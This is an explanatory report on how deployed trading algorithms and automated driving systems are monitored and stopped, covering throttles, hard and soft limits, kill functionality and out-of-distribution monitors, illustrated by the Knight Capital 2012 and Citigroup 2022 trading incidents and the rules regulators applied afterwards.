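# Monitoring and automatic shutdown of deployed autonomous systems in algorithmic trading and self-driving vehicles

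## How deployed automated systems are watched and stopped

In algorithmic trading and automated driving, companies let software act on its own. A trading algorithm can send orders faster than a person can read them, and a fleet of driverless cars makes decisions on many streets at once, so nobody can approve each action beforehand. Companies and regulators instead monitor the software after release. They measure what it does and the conditions it encounters, set limits that stop it automatically, and keep people ready to step in. A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while it operates and raises an alert or triggers a response.

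### What the software does

Guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), treats a set of computer instructions as a trading algorithm if it determines at least one feature of an order to buy or sell: whether to place it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. Some algorithms only split a large order into smaller ones, while others decide what to trade. A system still counts as a trading algorithm if a trader approves each order before it is sent, because the computer chose those details.

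An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. This definition comes from SAE International's engineering standard J3016, which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a University of York review, divides the work of such a system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software identifies objects such as pedestrians or lanes, a planner predicts what may happen next and picks a course, and controllers carry it out. Developers often use machine learning in the understanding and deciding stages, training a model on examples instead of writing out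 rules.

### Why testing before release leaves gaps

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, requires investment firms to set out their development and testing methods before they deploy or substantially update a trading algorithm. Firms must also pass a capacity test, showing that their systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. They use simulated markets to examine separately whether an algorithm trades sensibly on an unusual day.

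The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British financial regulator, covered ten trading firms. Some tested their algorithms on records of past market stress, some on invented scenarios and some on both. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or did not appear to cover a wide range of conditions. Even a careful replay differs from live trading because recorded prices do not react to the algorithm's orders. Firms in the sample also placed small pilot trades in the live market and scrutinised the results.

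The gap between testing and deployment is wider for self-driving vehicles than for trading algorithms. Hodge and colleagues argue that developers can neither fully specify an open environment at design time nor test a system against all of it. There are many rare situations, and some are too dangerous to stage just to collect data. Systems also change after testing. ESMA warns that small recalibrations of a trading algorithm can add up to a material change in its output that nobody has tested.

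### The monitoring loop

Monitoring after release follows a loop. The operator measures some quantity and compares it with a threshold. When the quantity crosses the threshold, the monitoring system sends an alert or takes an automatic action. The action leaves the deployed system in a particular state, and a person or program then decides whether to restart it.

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to use execution throttles, which limit how many times an algorithmic strategy can run. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Suppose a strategy buys 100 shares whenever a certain signal appears, the firm has set the limit at 50 repeats, and a fault makes the signal appear constantly. The system stops after 50 purchases, leaving the firm with 5,000 shares it may not want.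 The throttle prevents further purchases but does not reverse those already made, and the designated staff member has good reason to find out why the strategy kept repeating before re-enabling the system.

In the driving example from Brettin and colleagues, a car comes to a construction site. Its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for, does not include construction sites. The measured quantity is how well the surroundings match the ODD, and the threshold is the edge of the ODD. When the car reaches that threshold, it sends a request to a remote operator, who guides it through the site and then hands back control.

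This loop is most vulnerable while the operator is guiding the car remotely. If the radio link fails halfway through the site, the operator can no longer guide the car, and the ADS is outside the conditions it was designed for. Its emergency manoeuvres may not be designed for those conditions either, so the car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system can bring the car to an adequate minimal risk condition, which is J3016's term for the stable, stopped condition a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip.

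Stopping a vehicle does not always make it safe. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, this strategy was unsafe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of fallback methods, sets the stricter goal of bringing the vehicle to its minimal risk condition, for instance on the road shoulder, within a finite time and without breaking a safety constraint on the way. Similarly, the European Commission requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

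Restarting need not involve a person. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a design for a driving system's own supervisory software, a detected hazard can interrupt a recovery manoeuvre and trigger braking or a new plan. When the manoeuvre ends, the software checks the paths that the normal planner proposes and resumes normal driving once one of them passes. If none passes, it plans another recovery, and if it finds no acceptable path at all, it brakes conservatively. This last-resort braking is exempt from the check applied to the other paths, so it is the least assured action. Automatic restarting is attractive for a car in traffic, which can hardly wait for an investigation, but it means the system resumes before anyone has examined what went wrong.

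### Limits on actions and alarms about conditions

Like the throttle, the other pre-trade controls in RTS 6 act on what a system does. They check an order before it reaches the exchange, using price bands, caps on the order's value and size, and a cap on the number of messages. Firms also limit their position, which is how much of a security they hold or owe. In a car, the equivalent may be a cap on speed or a check on each command. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the results of a command over several steps. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission impossible to complete, the monitor replaces the command with a fallback, such as keeping to the lane and slowing down.

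Other monitors check the system's inputs. For example, they may warn that a price feed has gone stale or that camera images are unlike those in the training data.

Checks on a system's inputs can miss faults that limits on its actions catch, and vice versa. An algorithm trading on prices ten minutes old may send orders of ordinary size, which pass the size cap and also pass a price band that draws on the same old feed. Only a check on the age of the data would catch the fault. If the algorithm has fresh prices on a quiet day but a programming error makes it repeat the same order, the data alarm stays silent and the throttle stops the run. Similarly, a check for unfamiliar inputs could catch a car misreading a new sign while driving well below its speed cap, but a limit on where the car may drive would be needed if it planned a turn into a closed area on a clear and familiar street.

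The European Commission wants different controls for different risks, with checks before an order is sent, alerts during trading and further controls after the trade. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. A fast algorithm can send many orders in that time, so an alert cannot replace a cap applied before orders are sent.

### Out of bounds, unfamiliar or changed

An alarm for unfamiliar conditions needs a definition of "unfamiliar". The York review by Hodge and colleagues treats the trained model as an imperfect copy of the ODD, so it separates conditions outside the ODD from conditions inside it that the model has not learned well. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. The review's example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but poorly covered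 by training, because it appears in only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the data because of how the developers tuned the training.

These gaps call for different monitors. A location rule can detect that a European car is in China, but it would miss the rare sign, because the road and weather are as specified. Detecting the sign requires a monitor that compares the image with the training data. Input unlike a model's training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the model may not perform as well on it as it did in testing. Hodge and colleagues also apply the term to anything outside the operational design domain (ODD).

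A monitor that compares inputs with the training data may not flag a road sign that the model failed to learn. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore add monitors that look for evidence of error in the model's internal signals or its output. They stress that a model can fail on familiar data and succeed on unfamiliar data. This means an out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm is a reason for doubt but does not prove danger.

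A monitor may also fail to detect that the vehicle has left its operational design domain (ODD), in which case even a well-designed stopping manoeuvre will not be triggered. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) splits a safe response into three claims: the vehicle classifies the conditions correctly, it recognises from them that it has left its ODD, and this recognition leads to the stopping manoeuvre.

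Drift is a gradual or sudden change, after deployment, in the data or in the relation between data and outcome. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes while p(*y*|*x*), the probability that *y* is the correct answer given input *x*, stays the same, as when developers train a car's vision model on daytime images and the car then drives at night. In a concept shift, p(*y*|*x*) changes while p(*x*) stays the same. In trading, for example, a price pattern that used to come before a rise might now come before a fall. The inputs still look normal, so an alarm that checks only inputs does not go off, and the firm learns of the change from its results.

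### Two kinds of error and two kinds of limit

Any alarm can produce false alarms, which are alerts when nothing is wrong, and missed detections, which are failures to alert when something is. Adjusting the alarm's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, Dario and colleagues built an image monitor for a runway-detecting camera. It computes four simple properties of each picture, including brightness, and rejects the picture if any value falls among the extremes of the training data, for example the outermost 1%. If the cutoff were 5% instead, the monitor would catch more bad pictures but also reject more good ones, and a lower cutoff would have the opposite effect. To reduce both errors together, engineers need a measurement on which harmful and harmless cases overlap less.

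Adding monitors involves a similar trade-off. In the runway test, the model erred on about 20% of 2,212 images. Three monitors in series caught roughly half of those errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images, so about three in four rejections were false alarms. Dario and colleagues judge the remaining availability too low for safety-critical use. The count depends partly on how a false alarm is defined. If the aircraft was outside its approved approach path but the model still found the runway, the rejection counts as false, although a safety engineer might well want it.

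False alarms use up staff attention. The FCA found that some trading firms had only a few employees handling a large volume of market-abuse alerts, which put pressure on the investigation of each one.

One approach is to set two limits. A soft limit produces a warning that a person may override. A hard limit blocks the action or stops the system, and the operator cannot override it when it takes effect. In non-binding guidance, ESMA interprets RTS 6 as requiring hard limits and strongly recommends adding soft limits at lower levels. ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can lift it, or if a trader can get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. It also recommends that overriding a soft limit take some effort, such as typing the order in again.

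A hard limit binds the trader more than the firm, because the firm sets the level and can make exceptions. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional cases, for a specific trade, once the risk function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. A firm that wants fewer interruptions can also set its hard limit so high that it seldom applies. Below that limit, the firm relies on warnings and the people who read them.

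Self-driving cars also have early thresholds. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), operational design domain (ODD) monitors can detect an approaching limit and reduce the vehicle's functions before normal driving becomes unsafe. Because the vehicle responds automatically, there may be no warning that a person could dismiss.

### Where the stop sits

A stop can be built into the system, as the throttle and automatic braking are. Many firms in the FCA review ran their pre-trade controls on an internal server, so an order that breached them could not leave the firm's gateway. A stop acts fastest there, but if it shares data or code with the system it guards, it is also the most exposed to that system's faults.

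The operator may also have a way to stop the system. Under RTS 6, a trading firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange to which it connects, and it must know which algorithm and which trader each order came from. Without that record, it could only cancel everything. The European Commission also requires real-time monitoring by a risk function that does not report to the trader, which puts the decision partly with someone who has less to lose from a halt. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so the firm needs a separate plan for the positions it already holds. For cars, J3016 distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person may steer and brake, from remote assistance, in which that person gives information or advice to an automated driving system that keeps driving, so a company's staff may watch its fleet without being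 able to brake the cars.

Exchanges and regulators can stop automated trading when a firm cannot or will not stop itself. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as reprinted by the legal-information service Better Regulation, a trading venue must be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of the regulator, among others, and to cancel that member's unexecuted orders in certain circumstances. Exchanges can also pause trading for everyone after a large price move, a rule known as a circuit breaker. Road traffic has no exchange through which every manoeuvre must pass, so an outside authority has to act against the company after the fact, for example by suspending its permit, as California did with the robotaxi firm Cruise in 2023.

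## Knight Capital in 2012 and automatic limits on orders

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order software left it with billions of dollars in unwanted positions within 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, described what happened in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight had position limits and a risk monitor, but neither could stop the program that was sending the orders.

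### Old code on one server

The program was a router called SMARS. It took "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg had used a running count of the shares traded to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated the function after that, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

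In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for retail investors' orders. Its developers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes/no marker on an order, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

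On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

While processing 212 small customer orders, the router's faulty code generated millions of child orders and completed over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, which it owned, and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, which it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

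A cap on the size of each order would probably not have caught the fault at Knight, because the average execution was only about 100 shares, an ordinary size. The problem was the number of executions, roughly 19,000 for each customer order. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the excess almost at once, and the SEC listed the lack of such a check among Knight's failures.

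Knight did have a price control, which kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best quoted price at the time the router received the parent order. The control did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

### Monitoring that could not stop the router

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending automated emails about other orders for the same programme that were meant for pre-market trading. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. In the SEC's view, a procedure for including them in system monitoring could have prevented the incident. That may somewhat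 overstate how useful the emails were as a warning, which depends on how many similar messages staff received on a normal day. The SEC's order does not give that number.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up on PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, which tracked positions after trades had taken place. PMON relied entirely on people to spot problems. It generated no automated alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know an account's limit to recognise a breach. It also lagged when volume was high, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

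The unwanted shares were collecting in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an open customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which adds long and short holdings together instead of letting them cancel out. But the limit was not connected to order entry, so the router kept trading long after the account had passed it. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard for staff to work out quickly where the new ones were coming from. In one of its trading groups, Knight already had automatic stops that shut down trading for certain strategies when profit-and-loss limits were breached.

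Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to such an incident, and its technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. The team made the problem worse by undoing the most recent change, a natural response to a software fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, but Power Peg was still present on those servers, so further incoming orders activated it there too. Disconnecting the router first would have given the team time to discover this safely. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

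### How soon a cap would have acted

Knight's final gross position was about $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion. If it grew evenly over 45 minutes, it grew by about $148 million a minute. At that rate, a $100 million cap that automatically blocked further orders would have taken effect after roughly 100 ÷ 148 = 0.68 minutes, or about 40 seconds.

The position almost certainly did not grow at a steady rate. It probably grew faster after the failed repair, which spread Power Peg from one server to eight. The SEC's order does not give the time of the repair, so the times in this example are invented. If one server ran Power Peg for the first 20 minutes and all eight ran it for the remaining 25, with each server adding to the position at the same rate, the first server would have added only about $30 million a minute.

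| Cap on gross position | Time to reach it, even growth | Time to reach it, slow start |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | under 1 second | 4 seconds |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | 3 minutes 19 seconds |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | 21 minutes 38 seconds |

On either assumption, the $100 million cap stops the router at less than 2% of the position it eventually built. Knight lost about 7% of its gross position, so at the same rate it would have lost about $7 million on a $100 million position. The loss might well have been lower, since trading out of a smaller position moves prices less.

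The calculation also assumes that the cap counts orders still waiting at the exchanges. Otherwise those orders could execute after the cap took effect and push the position past it. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but those limits did not count outstanding orders.

It is less clear whether Knight could have operated under a $100 million cap on the whole firm. A brokerage of its size may have needed a higher limit for ordinary business, and the cap would then have blocked legitimate orders. A limit on the 33 Account alone could have been far tighter, because billions of dollars in unmatched trades was abnormal at any time of day. But an automatic stop at $2 million might still have produced false alarms, because the account held a mixture of positions.

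### What the Market Access Rule requires

US rules already required automatic limits on orders in 2012. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or an alternative trading system, including brokers that give customers this access.

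Before an order leaves, the broker's controls must check it against two kinds of financial limit. They must reject an order that would take total exposure, either a customer's or the broker's own, over a preset credit or capital threshold. To catch mistakes, they must reject orders that are outside appropriate price or size limits, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The short-period and duplicate tests matter most for a case like Knight's, where each order looked normal. The controls must also block orders that fail legal requirements, such as an order for a security the customer may not trade.

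The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, which keeps a customer from loosening its own limits. SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may use an exchange's risk tools, but must control them itself and investigate whether they work rather than take the supplier's word. Only the broker can adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The one exception to exclusive control is that a broker may assign certain legal checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better, but the first broker remains responsible. The staff also consider manual checks sufficient only for orders that people handle without any electronic system.

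At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls are effective and document the review, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Unlike EU rules, the rule's text does not require a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

Knight's staff reviewed its controls and concluded in 2011 that the firm complied. They had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that these functioned as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had another warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders from other systems. An annual review can therefore confirm that every listed control works without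 identifying where a control is missing.

### Enforcement and limits too high to matter

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. Exchanges had begun enforcing the rule earlier; the law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, notes that Nasdaq settled with the broker Jefferies in December 2011.

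The rule does not prescribe any numbers, and regulators' cases show that firms have set their limits too high to have any effect. The investment bank Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in one such case in 2016. The SEC's announcement, *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), gave the example of a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, which would have let through a single order 63 times the normal daily volume. Some other strategies had limits of up to 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The SEC found that Merrill had caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, including 99% falls in two companies' shares that reversed within seconds.

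Limits can also be too high at firms with no reported crash. The trading firm Flow Traders agreed to pay $50,000 to settle charges by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. According to FX News Group's *Flow Traders to pay $50k fine for alleged violations of FINRA rules*, the firm used less than 5% of its daily position limit for most of the securities reviewed between 2019 and 2023, so those positions could have grown twentyfold before the limit applied. For most securities sampled, the firm also allowed single orders larger than the average daily trading volume.

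A 2026 case suggests that fines do not always lead firms to fix their controls. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange fined the firm $85,000 over controls that were deficient from November 2021 to April 2026. *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, from the compliance news service FindKnowDo, describes two of them. One compared orders with a stock's average daily volume over 20 days, and the firm had set its limit at 500% before later reducing it to 30%. The other allowed prices up to 5% away from the market for stocks above $50, although the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%. An order 4% away could therefore pass the firm's check and produce a trade that the exchange might treat as a mistake. TD's predecessor, Cowen, had settled with four self-regulatory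 organisations in 2023 over some of the same deficiencies and told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but according to FindKnowDo it had not.

FX News Group's *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations* reports a $75,000 fine for a broker that failed to carry out the required yearly review from 2018 through 2024. *Equities Exchanges Disciplinary Actions*, a list kept by the exchange operator Cboe, includes a 5 August 2026 settlement with UBS Securities under the Market Access Rule but does not describe the conduct.

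Firms have a reason to leave some headroom in their limits, because order flow varies and a large customer order in a thinly traded stock can be legitimate even if it exceeds the stock's usual volume. SEC staff let firms use reasonable business judgment to set a capital or credit threshold, but expect them to show why they chose the number and how it meaningfully limits exposure. One solution is to set a tight normal limit and approve temporary increases, though an increase can become permanent if the firm does not restore the original limit. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that lacked adequate procedures for approving such increases or for making sure the limits returned to their original values.

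The harm from a loose limit depends on what it limits. In the Knight calculation, even a $1 billion cap on the total position would have stopped the router well before the 45 minutes were up, since a runaway total eventually reaches any cap below its final size. But Merrill's erroneous orders could crash a stock within seconds, so a size limit too loose to block such an order could not prevent the harm.

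Enforcement cases reveal little about how often limits succeed, because an order that a control correctly rejects rarely leads to a public settlement. Firms can gather some evidence themselves by testing their controls. FINRA recommends checking whether hard blocks trigger at their set levels and whether those levels would stop an erroneous order in different scenarios, such as a large order in a thinly traded stock.

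## Citigroup in 2022 and warnings that a trader could override

Knight Capital's position limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. Citigroup's London trading business had automatic limits on orders, which blocked more than half of a mistaken order on 2 May 2022. Much of the rest went ahead after a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large banks and investment firms, both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order from one control to the next.

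### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. A trader on the Delta 1 desk, which sells products that follow share prices closely, wanted to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of orders sent together. The spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order management system, PTE. The screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

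One field on the screen normally displayed the basket's value, which would have exposed the mistake. That morning its price feed was unavailable, so PTE multiplied 58 million by a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader checked only this one.

### The order's path through the controls

PTE's hard limits cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Its soft limits produced warnings at $50 million per order, at 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume, and at $100 million for the whole basket.

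At 8:56 a.m. PTE listed every breach in one pop-up window. The list had 711 lines, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 lines about hard limits, which leaves 646 warnings that the trader could override. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and did not give the total, saying only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The missing price data had therefore weakened two checks.

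PTE cancelled the 58 orders that breached a hard limit. It then displayed a final confirmation prompt with the correct total for the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. The trader had selected an algorithm that sells in small pieces throughout the day, following the stock's usual trading pattern, to get close to the volume-weighted average price (VWAP).

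| Control | What it caught | What it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | Nothing, because its price feed was missing | 349 orders, $444 billion |
| Hard limits on each order | 58 orders, $248 billion | 291 orders, $196 billion |
| Soft limits on each order and on the basket | Nothing, because the trader overrode the warnings | 291 orders, $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | Nothing, because the trader clicked "OK" | 291 orders, $196 billion |
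| CitiSmart's checks on arrival | 7 orders, $7 billion | 284 orders, $189 billion |
| Alerts for orders above $25 million | Nothing, because staff did not act on 284 alerts | 284 orders, $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during the sale | 242 orders, $163 billion, most of them already partly sold | 42 orders, $24.6 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader at 9:10:30 | All the shares not yet sold | $1.4 billion of completed sales |

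Citigroup's controls therefore blocked $255 billion before the sale began, but seven orders worth $7 billion of that were blocked partly by luck. CitiSmart rejected them because data were missing or their markets were closed for a holiday, not because of their size.

The algorithm also limited the damage by selling slowly. In just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Selling everything at once could have done far more harm before anyone noticed. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times what the trader had intended and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close.

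### Alerts that nobody acted on in time

If the algorithm sold at an even pace, it sold about $100 million a minute and passed the intended $58 million after roughly 35 seconds. CitiSmart generated all 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, before that point, but they did not block anything. They appeared on a screen that the Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched. A position on that desk had been vacant for a year, and at 8:48, eight minutes before the order, the desk handed its duties to another desk because of scheduled leave.

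The covering desk usually looked after orders from outside clients and didn't monitor suspensions of in-house orders. Its staff saw the market fall but did not connect it with their own firm. They called trading desks, read newswires and answered clients' questions about the drop, while the alerts on the monitoring system linked all 284 orders to a single desk and trader. A senior manager told them of Citigroup's part after the trader had cancelled the order.

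A second team monitored the firm's trading for signs of disorderly markets. Its system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team did not see most of the basket's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen, only to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order three and a half minutes later. At its average pace, the algorithm would have sold about another $350 million in that time.

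The suspensions were a much stronger sign of trouble than the alerts about large orders, because CitiSmart had stopped 242 orders from the same basket. But each suspension applied to only one order, and the rest kept trading. A rule that cancelled the whole basket once a certain share of its orders had been suspended could have ended the sale without anyone reading a screen.

Citigroup already had evidence that warnings were a weak control. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. That November a Delta 1 trader closed a pop-up and sent out a basket with price limits that a software update had added by mistake, causing the firm a minor loss. The trader explained that traders saw that pop-up frequently. People who often see a harmless warning learn to click through it, and PTE put its serious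 warnings in the same kind of window.

### The hard limits that were missing

Both regulators identified a hard limit on the basket's total value as the main control that should have prevented the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the firm had never introduced one in London. Citigroup also had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA concluded that either limit, if applied to the basket, would have cancelled every order in it.

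Some existing limits were too loose. An average order in the intended basket would have been worth about $166,000, while the hard limit allowed up to $2 billion. CitiSmart also suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. CitiSmart suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, when the original 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the sale. FINRA described the same problem at American brokers, where a temporary increase in a limit can become permanent.

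Within two weeks, Citigroup introduced the $4 billion basket limit and the 95% volume limit in London, cut the hard limit on each order to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following a trade through all of them. An end-to-end test could have shown that an absurdly large basket would reach the market if most of its orders were each under $2 billion.

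### What RTS 6 requires

The European Commission's RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, covers most of the stages at which Citigroup's controls failed. According to ESMA, firms must normally apply all five of the rule's pre-trade controls, from price bands to execution throttles, to every instrument they trade by algorithm. None of the five is a limit on the total value of a basket, so a firm could apply them all and still have the same gap as Citigroup.

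RTS 6 uses the term "kill functionality" for the emergency power to cancel unexecuted orders and requires that compliance staff can always reach someone with access to it. But a manually operated kill switch helps only once its operator knows there is a problem. On 2 May, the trader noticed nothing wrong until more than ten of the roughly 14 minutes of selling had passed.

The five-second deadline for real-time alerts would have made little difference at Citigroup, where alerts appeared quickly but staff did not act on them. In RTS 6, the European Commission addresses this problem by requiring risk and compliance staff to have the skills to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the people responsible for the trading.

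Firms must also assess themselves every year. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors check it, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies identified. The assessment includes the stress tests at twice the firm's recent peak volume, which cover the kill function and the alerts as well as the trading systems. These tests can show whether the software still produces alerts under heavy load, but not necessarily whether someone covering for an absent colleague will understand them.

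Citigroup's experience suggests that finding a weakness is easier than fixing it. The PRA acknowledged that by the end of May 2022 the firm had fixed a significant majority of the issues in its internal audit and compliance reports. But 21 months after the auditors' report on soft-limit overrides, a trader could still dismiss every soft warning with one click.

### What regulators found and asked for afterwards

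In its August 2025 review, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined, which trade mainly with their own money. Most of the weaknesses it reported concerned the people and procedures around the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced technology. Firms that bought algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some of these firms poorly understood how the supplier had developed the software.

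The FCA based these findings on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. Such evidence can show that a firm has controls and has considered where to set them. It is weaker evidence that the controls would stop a particular mistake, since several of Citigroup's controls worked as designed on 2 May but did not fully stop the trader's error. The FCA's follow-up was limited. It disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had asked two firms for attestations (formal assurances of progress) and had made no further data requests since the review.

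ESMA's briefing of 26 February 2026 came out of a joint review of pre-trade controls that European regulators began after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where Citigroup had made some of its sales. ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data and document their reasons, taking account of the type of trading, the instrument's liquidity and volatility, and their own risk tolerance. It also expects them to record how often each control triggers and to use those figures when they review the control's level. A firm that did this would have had a reason to revisit a 15% price threshold once the volatility of March 2020 had passed.

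If an algorithm splits a large order, ESMA expects limits on the original order, on each piece and on the running total of the pieces. Each piece may look ordinary even when the total is far too large, as happened at Knight. Citigroup's basket shows that the same reasoning applies to the total of the original orders.

ESMA also wants soft warnings to go to the staff who monitor trading in real time as well as to the trader, and it wants repeated warnings to prompt those staff to look for unusual activity. Under such a system, PTE's 646 soft warnings would have reached someone other than the trader who made the mistake. This would help only if the monitoring team had enough staff and its software did not filter out the warnings.

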